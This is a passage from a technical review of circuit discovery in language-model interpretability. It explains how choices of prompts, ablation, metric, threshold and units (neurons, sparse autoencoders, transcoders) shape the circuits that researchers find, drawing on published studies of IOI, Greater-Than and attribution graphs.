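Rewording the prompt slightly sometimes solved the problem. In one IOI example, the search failed to find a faithful circuit for the original prompt, but searches on paraphrases found small circuits that worked on the original. This led Wu and Barez to develop Best-of-N, a method that samples several candidates. With it, circuits containing 1.3% of the model's edges recovered about 60% of its performance on an MMLU question on average. Choosing the candidate that scores best on a single prompt carries some risk of picking one that fits by luck, since there are no other prompts to test it on.

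### Which prompt choices change the answer?

Using a new sample of similar prompts, or changing how common the words are, mostly changes which edges appear in the circuit. The resulting circuits do nearly the same job. Repeating the search helps show which edges are stable. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend at least three runs on separate samples, keeping the edges that appear in most of them.

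A different circuit may work when a prompt changes what the model must keep track of or where the answer is. In tests by Rai and colleagues, this happened when the prompt asked about the last object in a list instead of the first, and when labels replaced names. But not every such change matters, since adding a third number to a sum made no difference. Researchers can't easily predict which changes will matter, so they have to test each circuit on the other kinds of prompt.

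Mixing different kinds of prompt in one search is riskier, because the resulting circuit can be faithful to all of them without showing that the model processes them differently. Clustering can reveal some of these mixtures, but only among prompts that researchers thought to include. If Rai and colleagues had asked only about the first object in each list, no grouping of those prompts could have revealed that the circuit does much worse on the last object.

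## How much does it depend on the ablation, the metric and the threshold?

Even with the prompts fixed, a researcher has to choose what replaces a removed activation, which metric measures the effect, and how small a part's effect must be for it to be left out of the circuit. These choices can change both the circuit's score and which parts it contains.

### What each ablation removes

Replacing an activation with zeros removes all the information it carried, while replacing it with an average or counterfactual value keeps whatever the prompts share. In IOI, this includes the fact that the next word should be a name. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders recommend zeros to researchers who want the circuit to include the mechanism that makes the model output a name, and averages to those who only want to know how the model picks the right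 name.

The two kinds of ablation can lead to opposite conclusions about the same parts. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, gave the small language model Qwen3-0.6B ten questions about capital cities, each with two possible answers. For each question, Yavuz selected the 12 MLP neurons whose removal seemed to matter most. Setting them to zero lowered the logit difference between the right and wrong options by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the selected neurons' activations with their values from other capital questions also had almost no effect, because those activations barely change between questions. They typically deviate by 0.12 from an average whose typical size is 2.53. The model depends on this constant signal, but Yavuz found no evidence that it carries information about the particular question. A researcher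 who only set neurons to zero could easily have mistaken these for the part of the model that recalls capitals.

The same distinction may explain why ACDC recovered two Tracr circuits perfectly when it replaced activations with zeros, but did badly when it replaced them with activations from other inputs. Miller and colleagues looked at the model that computes the share of items in a list that are "x". One of its edges carries only the items' positions, which are the same for every input. The circuit needs this edge when the replacements are zeros, which destroy the position information, but not when they are activations from another input, which preserve it.

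Conmy and colleagues had included this edge in the reference circuits for both tests. Miller and colleagues changed those circuits to include only the edges that matter when activations come from other inputs. ACDC then recovered both circuits perfectly, as did edge versions of subnetwork probing and HISP. Comparing a search result with a reference circuit can therefore mislead if the two are based on different ablations.

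Researchers also choose whether to ablate nodes or edges. Ablating a node changes what every later part receives from it, while ablating an edge changes what only one later part receives. Researchers can also ablate complete paths from input to output, but this is often impractical because the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers.

### Re-scoring published circuits

Miller and colleagues compared the ablation methods of seven earlier studies and found that no two were the same. They then re-scored the manual IOI circuit under different settings. The original score of 87% came from replacing the outputs of ablated nodes with averages and keeping each head only at the token positions where the circuit needs it.

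| Change to the test | Effect on the IOI circuit's score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of nodes | Substantially higher |
| Use counterfactual values instead of averages | Lower, though for edges the difference could be chance |
| Ignore the token positions in the circuit | Lower |
| Take the averages over more prompts | Higher |
| Test on sentences where the repeated name comes first | Higher than where the other name comes first |
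| Calculate a percentage for each prompt, then average | Substantially higher |

Some combinations scored above 100%, and others scored below 0%, meaning the circuit preferred the wrong name. Wang and colleagues described their circuit in terms of edges and token positions, so the closest test of their claim ablates edges and distinguishes token positions. The median score on that test was well over 100%. Miller and colleagues suggest that the IOI team would have been less confident if they had seen such scores, and might have included different edges.

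The last row of the table concerns only the order of the arithmetic. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, and the circuit's is 3 on the first and 2 on the second. Both average 2.5, so the circuit recovers 100% if the logit differences are averaged before dividing. If the percentage is calculated for each prompt first, the results are 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%.

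An average score can also hide large differences between prompts. For the IOI circuit, the middle half of the prompts' scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few prompts had scores in the tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the full model's logit difference is close to 0. Miller and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the worst cases as well as the average.

They found similar problems with two other manual circuits. The circuit that completes Python documentation strings scored much better when edges were ablated with averages than with counterfactual values. The other circuit recalls which of three sports an athlete plays, and its accuracy fell to 0% with counterfactual values. The counterfactual prompt always names an athlete from a different sport, so the replaced activations favour a wrong answer. Averages favour no sport, and a model with every part averaged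 is right about a third of the time. However, the researchers who found this circuit were looking for where the model recalls the fact, not for a complete circuit, so the low score does not contradict their findings.

### Logit difference or KL divergence?

The logit difference compares only two tokens, so it misses any part of the model that affects both equally. Suppose a model gives "Mary" a logit of 5, "John" 2 and "the" 4, and all other tokens have negligible probability. Removing one part lowers the logits of both names by 3. The logit difference is still 3, but the probability of "Mary" falls from 71% to 12%, and "the" becomes the most likely token. KL divergence would reflect this change because it covers the whole vocabulary.

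KL divergence can miss parts when the model is already confident. Suppose only the two names matter and removing a part lowers the logit difference from 8 to 5. The probability of "Mary" falls only from 99.97% to 99.3%, and the KL divergence is about 0.005. ACDC would delete this part at the threshold of 0.0575 that Conmy and colleagues used for IOI, even though the logit difference falls by more than a third.

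The choice of metric matters most for parts of the model that work against the right answer, such as the negative name movers, which ACDC never found when it used the logit difference. A search that maximises the logit difference deletes these parts and can return a circuit that does the task better than the full model. Conmy and colleagues found IOI circuits with logit differences above 15, compared with about 4 for the full model.

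They tried two ways to repair the logit difference. The first penalised any departure from the full model's value. This was unstable because whether ACDC deleted a part depended on whether the current circuit's logit difference was above or below the full model's. In one run of an early version, the logit difference ranged from 1.5 to 5.0. The second deleted an edge only if removing it changed the logit difference very little in either direction. On IOI, this recovered the manual circuit even less well than the original rule.

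Conmy and colleagues conclude that KL divergence, which needs no list of right and wrong answers, is the least flawed of the measures they tried. But it did not do best on every task. On documentation strings, the circuit they found with the logit difference at a threshold of 0.067 included a supporting head that was absent from the circuit they found with KL divergence at 0.095.

### How much should the search remove?

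A higher threshold gives a smaller but usually less faithful circuit. The table shows ACDC's results on documentation strings. A lower KL divergence means the circuit's output is closer to the full model's.

| Measure and threshold | Edges | KL divergence | Mean logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 1,377 | 0 | 0.48 |
| KL divergence, 0.005 | 258 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| Logit difference, 0.067 | 98 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
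| KL divergence, 0.095 | 34 | 1.2 | −1.7 |

The 34-edge circuit is the easiest to draw and explain, and the 258-edge circuit is much harder to read. But the smaller circuit on average scores a wrong answer above the correct one, while the larger one does the task correctly. These results don't determine how small the circuit should be. Thresholds also aren't comparable across metrics, because 0.067 in logits is a different amount from 0.067 in KL divergence.

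For behaviours with a manual circuit, researchers can see which thresholds reproduce it. For a new behaviour, they have no manual circuit to compare against and often set the size directly, as Rai and colleagues did when they kept the top 5% of edges. The MIB benchmark scores circuits of nine sizes, which is enough to compare algorithms, but researchers still have to choose which of the nine to explain. It also helps to check that a conclusion holds at nearby thresholds, as Bayat Makou and colleagues did for their copying circuits.

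### Hypothesis tests

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, developed statistical tests of whether a finished circuit has the properties that researchers want. Three of the tests are strict:

- **Equivalence.** The circuit should do better than the full model on about half of the prompts and worse on the other half. With the team's tolerance of 0.1, the share can be anywhere from 40% to 60%.
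- **Independence.** With the circuit removed, the rest of the model's score on a prompt should be unrelated to the full model's score.
- **Minimality.** Every edge should matter more than a useless one. To find out how much useless edges matter, the team added random paths to the circuit and measured the effect of cutting one of the new edges. A circuit fails if at least one of its own edges clearly does not beat 90% of these.

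Two Tracr circuits passed all three tests. A manual circuit for induction passed the independence and minimality tests, and the circuit for documentation strings passed only the minimality test. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits failed all three.

A pass on the first two tests is weaker evidence than a failure. Both tests assume the circuit is ideal until the data show otherwise, so a poor circuit can pass if there are too few prompts. Shi and colleagues did not study how often this happens. The equivalence test also counts only how often the circuit does better than the full model, not by how much.

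These manual circuits were far from minimal. Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the edges in the Greater-Than circuit and about 20% of those in the IOI circuit with little effect on faithfulness. Some of the surplus edges may come from converting the original diagrams into lists of edges, but the result still suggests that a search could shrink the circuits considerably.

Two flexible tests compare the circuit with random ones. In the first, both the IOI and Greater-Than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits 90% of the size of the full model. The second compares the damage from removing the circuit with the damage from removing a random one. When the removed activations were replaced with counterfactual ones, removing the IOI or Greater-Than circuit did more damage than removing the entire model. This did not happen when they were replaced with zeros. Shi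 and colleagues conclude that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge its quality.

The tests therefore still depend on the ablation, and they add more choices, such as the tolerance, the 90% mark, the significance level and how to draw random circuits. Their advantage over an ordinary threshold is a standard that researchers can state before seeing the result and that compares each edge with edges expected to do nothing.

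### Varying all the choices at once

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) measured how much these choices matter in combination, but only for IOI in GPT-2 Small. It varied the search objective, ablation, counterfactual prompts, metric, threshold, prompt variant and random sample of prompts, using only options from published software. Of the 15,840 combinations, 7,561 returned a circuit that met the threshold.

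Mahale used a fixed program to turn each circuit into a short statement of the kind a company might file under the EU's AI Act. Each statement gives the circuit's size class and whether the circuit lies mainly in the early, middle or late layers. Mahale then counted how often two circuits led to different statements.

| Choice held fixed | Pairs with different statements |
|---|---|
| None | 73.2% |
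| Metric | 59.4% |
| Ablation | 70.1% |
| Search objective | 70.2% |
| Threshold | 70.7% |
| Counterfactual prompts | 70.9% |
| Prompt variant | 72.3% |
| Random sample of prompts | 73.1% |

The most common conclusion was that the behaviour is in the early layers (41% of circuits), followed by the late layers (28%). Agreeing on a metric helps the most, but agreeing on any one choice is far from enough to settle where the behaviour is.

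Much of the disagreement comes from comparing circuits of very different sizes. About a third of the circuits have only 10 edges, while others have up to 10,000. However good the search, a circuit of 10 edges can share at most 0.1% of the combined edges with one of 10,000. This makes the median overlap of 4% that Mahale reports less alarming. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and dropped size from the statement, the share of conflicting pairs fell to 27%, compared with 38% for random circuits. The searches do find something stable, but more than a quarter of the pairs still conflict over which layers are responsible.

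### Is there only one right circuit?

Even if researchers agreed on every setting, they might not get a single answer. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to check every possible circuit. Their main example has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. They trained it to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1.

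They looked for circuits first and then for explanations, as most circuit studies do. They deleted every possible combination of neurons and connections, each time running what was left as a separate network. In 85 cases, that network still computed XOR without error.

They then tried to explain each of the 85 circuits by labelling its neurons with logic gates such as AND and OR. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when only one is 1, and 2 when both are 1. The neuron computes OR if activations of 1 and above count as "on", and AND if only 2 does. Either label is valid as long as the later neurons can be labelled consistently with it. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 consistent sets of labels, for a total of about 45,500 explanations.

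The team also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two different procedures for computing XOR and looking for neurons that behaved like the intermediate steps of each. Neurons counted as a match only if they responded to interventions exactly as the procedure predicted. The team found 159 matches, with at least one for each procedure, so even this stricter causal test could not determine which procedure the network uses, or where.

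The median number of explanations, counted as labelled circuits, rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons. No network had only one explanation, and choosing the smallest circuit did not single one out.

A test with only four possible inputs is easy to pass, which probably inflates the number of explanations. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network to compute several gates at once, the number of explanations per gate fell, but it levelled off after four gates. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. They accept that these networks differ drastically from language models, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scales has to show why.

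### Evidence from language models

Yavuz checked every subset of a small group of neurons, although nobody can check every circuit in a language model. The models answered questions that required two steps, such as naming the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a simpler question about the first step, whose answer here is "France". Across three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, this made the model prefer the intermediate answer to the final one in 28 of 32 cases, while using random neurons never did.

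Yavuz then patched all 4,096 subsets of each group. The smallest subset that changed the answer had between one and eight neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model was less confident and in 4 of the 13 where it was more confident. However, Yavuz chose the confidence cutoff after seeing some of the data.

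This is weaker than finding two complete circuits. If the model is nearly undecided, a small change to almost any relevant neurons may be enough to change its answer. Part of the effect is also disruption, since patching in activations from an unrelated two-step question lowered the preference for the right answer too, typically by 85% to 92% depending on the model. The experiment does show that when patching 12 neurons changes an answer, patching other neurons might have changed it too.

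Bayat Makou and colleagues also see their results on Pythia models as a sign that the problem extends beyond toy networks. But the different circuits they found mostly did the same job, which is less troubling than finding circuits that imply different procedures. *Certified Circuits* (2026) takes a more practical approach and aims to guarantee that a circuit stays stable when the examples change.

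### Arbitrary settings or part of the question?

One view is that these choices undermine circuit discovery. If two competent researchers can study the same behaviour in the same model and place it in different layers, their circuits reflect their settings as well as the model. Mahale concludes that circuits are not yet reliable enough to serve as regulatory evidence. Even a perfect score may leave thousands of incompatible explanations, as in the XOR results.

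The other view is that these choices define the researcher's question. Miller and colleagues write, "The task cannot be separated from the ablation methodology." For example, whether the circuit for counting "x" includes the edge that carries positions depends on whether working out the positions is part of the task. Similarly, whether the IOI circuit includes the negative heads depends on whether the researcher wants to explain how the model gets the name right or everything that affects its choice. The weights can't settle these questions, so the researcher has to specify what the circuit is for before an algorithm can answer them.

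This defence works well for the choice between zero and mean ablation, or between logit difference and KL divergence. It works less well for whether one averages before or after dividing, or for the number of prompts averaged over, because these affect the score but few researchers would say they change what they want to know. Software could vary such settings automatically and report which parts of the circuit remain.

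Redundancy is a separate problem, because even a precise question can have several correct answers. Méloux and colleagues point out that this may not matter if the goal is to predict or control the model, since any explanation that does so reliably is good enough. Physicists similarly use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world differently but make the same predictions. For researchers who want to know which procedure the network really follows, Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter standards, such as requiring an explanation to account for the parts it leaves out.

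## Who decides what the parts of a circuit are?

A search algorithm can only keep or remove parts that are in its graph, so someone has to decide what those parts are before the search begins. Attention heads and MLP layers are the easiest choice because the architecture separates them. But one head or layer can perform many unrelated functions in different texts, so knowing that it belongs to a circuit reveals little about what it contributes.

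Single neurons are much finer units, but many of them respond to several unrelated things. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual explanation, called superposition, which is that a model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons.

Researchers can instead train a second network to find better units, which they call features. A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation x as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary:

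x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε

Each v is a fixed direction for one feature, and each f is how active that feature is. Most of the f values are 0 on any given text. The constant b is the same for every text, and the error ε is the part of x that the autoencoder does not reproduce. A transcoder also uses sparse features, but it takes the input of an MLP layer and predicts the layer's output. Its features therefore describe steps in the layer's computation, while an autoencoder's features describe only the result.

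Neither method gives a neutral list of the model's concepts, because a person sets the size of the dictionary and the penalty for using many features at once. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, completes with "during". No single feature was active on all twelve, and features seemed to become more specialised as the dictionary grew. One part of a circuit found with a small dictionary may therefore appear as several parts with a larger one.

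### Token positions

Researchers also have to decide whether a head counts as one part or as a separate part at each position in the text. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* that existing search methods treat a component as equally relevant at every position. This is why ACDC could not show that one head in the documentation-string circuit does two different jobs. These methods can also discard a head whose effects at different positions add up to zero, such as one that raises the logit difference by 0.5 through one position and lowers it by 0.5 through another.

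Separating positions makes the graph much larger. GPT-2 Small has 156 heads and MLPs, so the graph for a 15-token prompt would have 2,340 nodes. Each position also has to have the same role across prompts. The IOI templates ensured this, but in ordinary text the fifth token may be the subject of one sentence and the verb of another.

Haklay and colleagues solve this with a dataset schema, which divides prompts of different lengths into spans that play similar roles. An IOI schema, for example, could have separate spans for the first name, the second name, the repeated name and the place, however many tokens each contains. The team extends edge attribution patching to distinguish between positions, and reports a better trade-off between circuit size and faithfulness than earlier methods. They describe the discovery process as fully automated, but any schema, whether written by a person or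 a program, depends on an assumption about which words play the same role. If an IOI schema put both mentions of "John" in one span, the search could not separate the two positions that the model has to compare.

### Sparse feature circuits

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used learned features as the nodes of a circuit. They trained sparse autoencoders on the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of every layer in Pythia-70M. Their method then works as follows:

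1. Run the model and split each activation into features and an error term. Each feature or error at a token position is a node.
2. Estimate how much the output would change if the node took its value from the counterfactual prompt. The program uses integrated gradients with ten steps and averages over prompts.
3. Keep the nodes whose estimated effect, in either direction, is above a threshold.
4. Score the edges in a similar way and apply a second threshold.
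5. Read the remaining features by looking at the texts that activate them and the tokens they promote.

The error nodes are necessary because the features only approximate the model. Errors accounted for 1% to 15% of the variance in the activations. When the team removed the errors in the residual stream, performance dropped severely, so part of each circuit remains unexplained even if a person can interpret every feature.

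On subject–verb agreement, circuits with fewer than 100 nodes recovered most of the model's performance, while recovering half took about 1,500 neurons. The comparison is not entirely fair, because a single error node can carry everything an autoencoder missed. Marks and colleagues therefore also tested circuits without some or all of the error nodes. Removing the errors from the attention and MLP outputs reduced performance less than removing them from the residual stream.

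Even circuits of this size take a lot of work to read. For sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", the team raised the node threshold to keep the number of labels manageable. The resulting 86-node circuit gives a clear account, but its faithfulness is 0.21, meaning it recovers only about a fifth of the behaviour. One route in the circuit detects whether the subject is singular or plural and promotes matching verbs, and another carries this information past the end of the clause.

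The features were also useful in practice. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier on biographies of male professors and female nurses, so that it could rely on gender instead of profession. They read the 67 features in its circuit and removed the 55 they judged irrelevant to profession. On a balanced set of biographies, accuracy on profession rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, while the classifier's agreement with gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%, close to chance. They abandoned the same procedure with neurons because they could interpret almost none of them. They also used labelled examples to find the 55 neurons that contributed most to the gender signal, but removing these raised accuracy only to 75.5%.

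A small replication on GPT-2 Small was less successful. The feature with the most influence on the final prediction matched the model's top choice for only two of five prompts. Those choices were a closing bracket and "question" after "To be or not to be, that is the". The three mismatches are weak evidence of failure, since several features can produce a token together. After "The biggest name in basketball is Michael", the top feature promoted the surnames of various Michaels, and a separate basketball feature could have narrowed the choice to "Jordan". However, most of the features that fed into the two matching ones had no clear meaning, which makes the whole computation hard to follow.

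### Attribution graphs

Ameisen and colleagues, at Anthropic, used a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The predicted MLP output at layer ℓ is

ŷ_ℓ = Σ W_k→ℓ a_k, summed over layers k ≤ ℓ

where a_k holds the activations of the features at layer k, and W_k→ℓ turns them into a contribution to layer ℓ. Training reduces the gap between the predicted and real outputs, with a penalty for active features. The largest transcoders had 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

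The team builds a graph for one prompt at a time:

1. Replace the model's MLPs with the transcoder. The result is the replacement model.
2. Add an error node wherever the transcoder's prediction differs from the real MLP output on this prompt.
3. Freeze the attention patterns and normalisation factors at the values they had in the original model.
4. Calculate the edges. With these values frozen, the effect of one feature on another is linear, so an edge is the activation of the source feature times a fixed weight. The edges into a feature add up to its total input.
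5. Prune the graph and read what is left, usually after grouping similar features by hand into supernodes.

Without the corrections in steps 2 and 3, the replacement for the 18-layer model chose the same top token as the original on about half of the test prompts, all of which the original completed correctly with less than 80% confidence. With the corrections, the outputs match exactly, but only because the error nodes supply whatever is missing, so the match is not evidence that the two models use the same mechanism.

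### What the pruning threshold does

Before pruning, a graph can have millions of edges. The program rescales the edges into each node so that their absolute values add up to 1, then calculates how much every node influences the output along all paths:

B = A + A² + A³ + …

The matrix A contains the rescaled edges, A² the paths with two edges, A³ those with three, and so on. The program ranks the nodes by influence and keeps the highest-ranked ones until their combined influence reaches a chosen share of the total.

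Suppose the output "Austin" gets 70% of its input from a "say Austin" feature and 30% from a "Texas" feature. "Say Austin" gets half of its input from "Texas" and half from "capital". Ignoring all other nodes, "say Austin" has an influence of 0.70, "Texas" has 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.5 = 0.65, and "capital" has 0.70 × 0.5 = 0.35. At a threshold of 0.8, the program keeps "say Austin" and "Texas", which account for 79% of the total influence, and removes "capital". A reader would then see how Texas leads to Austin, but not why the model names a capital.

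Ameisen and colleagues pruned the graph for one acronym prompt at four thresholds. Their completeness score measures the share of input to important nodes that comes from sources other than error nodes, with pruned nodes counted as error nodes. This score is unrelated to the completeness test for ordinary circuits.

| Threshold | Nodes | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
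| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

Lowering the threshold from its highest value to its lowest removes 89% of the nodes and reduces the score by a third. The team calls its default thresholds arbitrary and says it chose them by hand to keep important paths while making the graphs small enough to read.

Pruned graphs often contain hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so published diagrams show only a selection. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure how much of the behaviour these selections explain, because the diagrams often leave out dull but necessary parts, such as features that recognise a maths problem. The final circuit therefore depends as much on what the researcher finds interesting as on the pruning threshold.

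### What the graphs leave out

Freezing attention hides why a head attends to a particular word. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model continues with "Sally". The attribution graph links the earlier "Sally" to the output, but it doesn't show that the model attended to that word because it followed "Aunt". Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that older methods could explain this. An attribution graph for IOI would have a similar gap, since the S-inhibition heads work by changing where the name movers attend.

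The team found many prompts for which this made the graphs "essentially useless". When Claude 3.5 Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the model's answer, "B", to a feature for text that follows "(b)". It did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct. For a disguised request for malware, almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so nobody could trace what led the model to refuse.

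The graphs also include only active features by default, but a model may invent an answer because something has switched off the features that normally make it decline. To find such features, the team compared prompts about known and unknown people, which again required a well-chosen counterfactual.

A graph is only a hypothesis until researchers change features in the original model and check the results. Across 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.72 between one feature's influence on another in the graph and the effect of removing the first feature. They also found that the replacement model and the original responded similarly to the same changes one layer later, but diverged over further layers.

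The intervention tests that support individual case studies are easier to pass, because the team usually changed several features at once, often setting them to the negative of their normal values, and chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect. With attention frozen, the direct effect of one feature on the next is also almost certain to appear, so the effects further along the path are the real test.

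Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*, a third-party summary of the method, reports that it gives satisfying insight on about 25% of prompts. That makes the method useful for exploring a model, but not for analysing large batches of prompts. The figure is rough, because people can disagree about what counts as satisfying.

### What other groups found

Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations reviewed the replications in *The Circuits Research Landscape* (2025). Several groups had written their own software for attribution graphs and reproduced many of the original findings. The graphs generally made sense, though some components were unreadable and some pieces were missing. Given the prompt "The state containing Dallas has its capital in", Gemma-2-2B activated "Texas" features and then "say Austin" features. It also had a direct path from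 Dallas to Austin, so the two-step account was correct but incomplete.

These replications used smaller models, and the mechanisms were often less interesting than those in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In many cases, there were too many error nodes to trace the important parts. Each graph also covers a single prompt, so it can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but not directly how it adds any two numbers.

The group also tested how to train transcoders for GPT-2 Small. Cross-layer transcoders generally did better than per-layer ones, which predict only their own layer's output, even when both had the same number of parameters. The best way to reach a given graph size was to train a transcoder with about 5 to 10 times more active features than needed, then prune the excess. Researchers therefore have to balance the number of active features against the amount of pruning, and different combinations can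 give graphs of the same size but different quality.

### Are learned features needed?

Training a dictionary takes a lot of compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that a cross-layer transcoder for Gemma 2 9B would take about 3,844 hours to train on an Nvidia H100. If ordinary neurons worked as well as dictionary features, researchers could avoid both this training and the error nodes.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* argues that earlier comparisons used the wrong neurons. An MLP passes each of its activations separately through a nonlinear function, then mixes them into the output it adds to the residual stream. Marks and colleagues used the numbers in that output as their MLP neurons. But the nonlinear function acts on each activation before mixing, so an activation is more likely than an output number to have its own role.

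The team compared the two on subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. Circuits made of activations were about 100 times smaller than those made of outputs. With integrated gradients, sparse autoencoders still did slightly better than activations. The team then switched to relevance patching, which freezes the nonlinear steps and needs one backward pass instead of ten. With this change, about 200 neurons gave almost perfect faithfulness and completeness, similar to autoencoder features. Activations also gave the smallest circuits when the scoring used no counterfactual prompts.

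The result weakens the case that a circuit must be built from learned features to be small, but it doesn't show that neurons are as easy to interpret as those features. When the team selected edges as well as neurons, a circuit with over 80% faithfulness still needed about 100,000 edges. The team also says that reasonably complete circuits contain too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

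The team also traced how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct names the capital of the state containing Dallas. The program found 257 neurons, from which the researchers picked 23 with meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups that matched the categories from Anthropic's work, including "Texas" and "say a capital". The researchers already knew those categories when they chose the neurons, which weakens the match as evidence. However, changing the activations of five of the six groups changed the model's top answer in the expected way. In most of 50 similar questions, adjusting a single "say a capital" neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital.

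Ameisen and colleagues had found that both kinds of transcoder clearly outperformed neurons. But their comparison included only neurons with activations above a cut-off, whereas the later study chose neurons by their estimated effect on the output. A neuron with a small activation can still have a large effect, so the two results do not directly conflict.

### The same behaviour in different units

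Comparing accounts of the same behaviour shows which conclusions depend on the units.

| Behaviour | Units | Account |
|---|---|---|
| Greater-Than in GPT-2 Small | Heads and MLP layers | Heads pass on the start year, and late MLPs favour higher years |
| | Cross-layer transcoder features | Some features respond only to start years in a narrow range; others promote high numbers whatever the year |
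| "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" in the 18-layer model | Per-layer transcoder features | A path of seven "Copenhagen" features, one after another |
| | Cross-layer transcoder features | "Copenhagen" features in the first layer only |
| Addition in language models | Directions found by comparing many numbers | Numbers lie on a spiral, and the model adds them with trigonometric operations |
| | Transcoder features | Lookup features for particular combinations, such as numbers ending in 6 and 9 |

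The AI company Goodfire applied a transcoder to the Greater-Than behaviour, which Hanna, Liu and Variengien had analyzed by hand. One of the transcoder's features promotes even years after odd ones, which does not help with the task. Lindsey and colleagues think the transcoder's narrow features probably result from the way training rewards sparsity. They suggest that comparing graphs for many start years could reveal a more general mechanism.

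In the Copenhagen example, the cross-layer graph's shorter path is easier to read but may be less accurate. The per-layer graph shows "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features reinforcing each other over several layers, and the cross-layer graph leaves this out. If the original model works this way too, the cross-layer graph misrepresents its mechanism. But the per-layer graph may show one lasting signal as many separate parts. The graphs alone can't establish how many steps the model takes.

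For addition, Lindsey and colleagues warn that transcoders can "shatter" geometric structures, for example by splitting a spiral of numbers into separate features. This can happen because training rewards transcoders for preserving the information in each activation, but not the relationships between activations. Ameisen and colleagues see the feature-based and trigonometric accounts as complementary, since some features track a number's last digit and others its approximate size, much like different parts of the trigonometric method.

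The broad steps of a circuit seem to depend less on the choice of units. Researchers have found a "Texas" step between "Dallas" and "Austin" using cross-layer transcoders, per-layer transcoders and plain neurons, in several models. Interventions on the neurons also support this step. Claims about the number of parts, the length of a path, or whether the model follows a general rule or a list of special cases need more caution, because these can change with the dictionary even when the model stays the same.

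## Can a program choose which behaviour to study?

In almost every search described so far, a person first picked a behaviour and represented it with a set of prompts. Rai and colleagues call this hypothesis-driven circuit discovery, because it rests on an untested assumption that a single mechanism carries out the task.

Choosing the behaviour is hard to automate because most search methods need a measure of the behaviour and a set of counterfactual prompts, and both depend on knowing what the behaviour is. For IOI, the measure compares the logits of two names, and the counterfactual prompts remove the repetition of one of them. Someone would have no reason to write such prompts without already suspecting that the repetition matters. Ordinary text, such as a web page, doesn't include a wrong answer to compare or an altered version to use as a counterfactual.

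A method from 2024 avoids the measure but not the altered prompts. O'Neill and Bui (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models*, find the attention heads in a circuit without ablating anything:

1. Write positive prompts that bring out the behaviour and similar negative prompts that have no right answer. For Greater-Than, "The AI war lasted from 2024 to 20" is positive and "The AI war lasted from 2024 to 19" is negative.
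2. Train a small sparse autoencoder on the outputs of all the heads, using only ten prompts.
3. For each head and prompt, record which feature is most active.
4. Count the features that a head uses on positive prompts but never on negative ones. Heads with high counts form the circuit.

O'Neill and Bui's method takes less than 15 seconds on GPT-2 Small. It matched the heads in three manual circuits better than ACDC, subnetwork probing and HISP did, and it found the negative name movers that ACDC had trouble with. But it identifies the behaviour only from the contrast between positive and negative prompts, so O'Neill and Bui say that they "cannot do unsupervised circuit discovery". A person has to craft negative prompts that resemble the positive ones but still switch off the circuit, and the results were worse when the negative prompts were constructed in other ways.

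They planned to gather prompts automatically with quanta discovery, a clustering technique that Michaud and colleagues introduced in 2023. Marks and colleagues were already using a version of it in parallel work.

### Clustering text by what happens inside the model

Quanta discovery clusters predictions by the gradient of each prediction's loss with respect to the model's weights. This gradient measures how much a small change in each weight would affect the loss. Predictions with similar gradients probably depend on the same weights, so a cluster of them is a candidate behaviour, even if nobody has named it.

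Marks and colleagues applied this idea to Pythia-70M and then searched for a sparse feature circuit for each cluster:

1. Take text from The Pile, a large public collection, and keep the tokens that the model predicts correctly with a loss below 0.1 or 0.3, depending on the experiment. These limits correspond to probabilities above about 90% and 74%.
2. Discard a token if it already followed the same preceding token earlier in the text, since the model could simply be repeating the pair.
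3. Describe each remaining prediction by a list of numbers. The team tried weight gradients, activations, and the estimated effects of activations on the prediction.
4. Cluster the predictions. The team clustered 100,000 predictions by their weight gradients, and 8,192 when it used the other descriptions.
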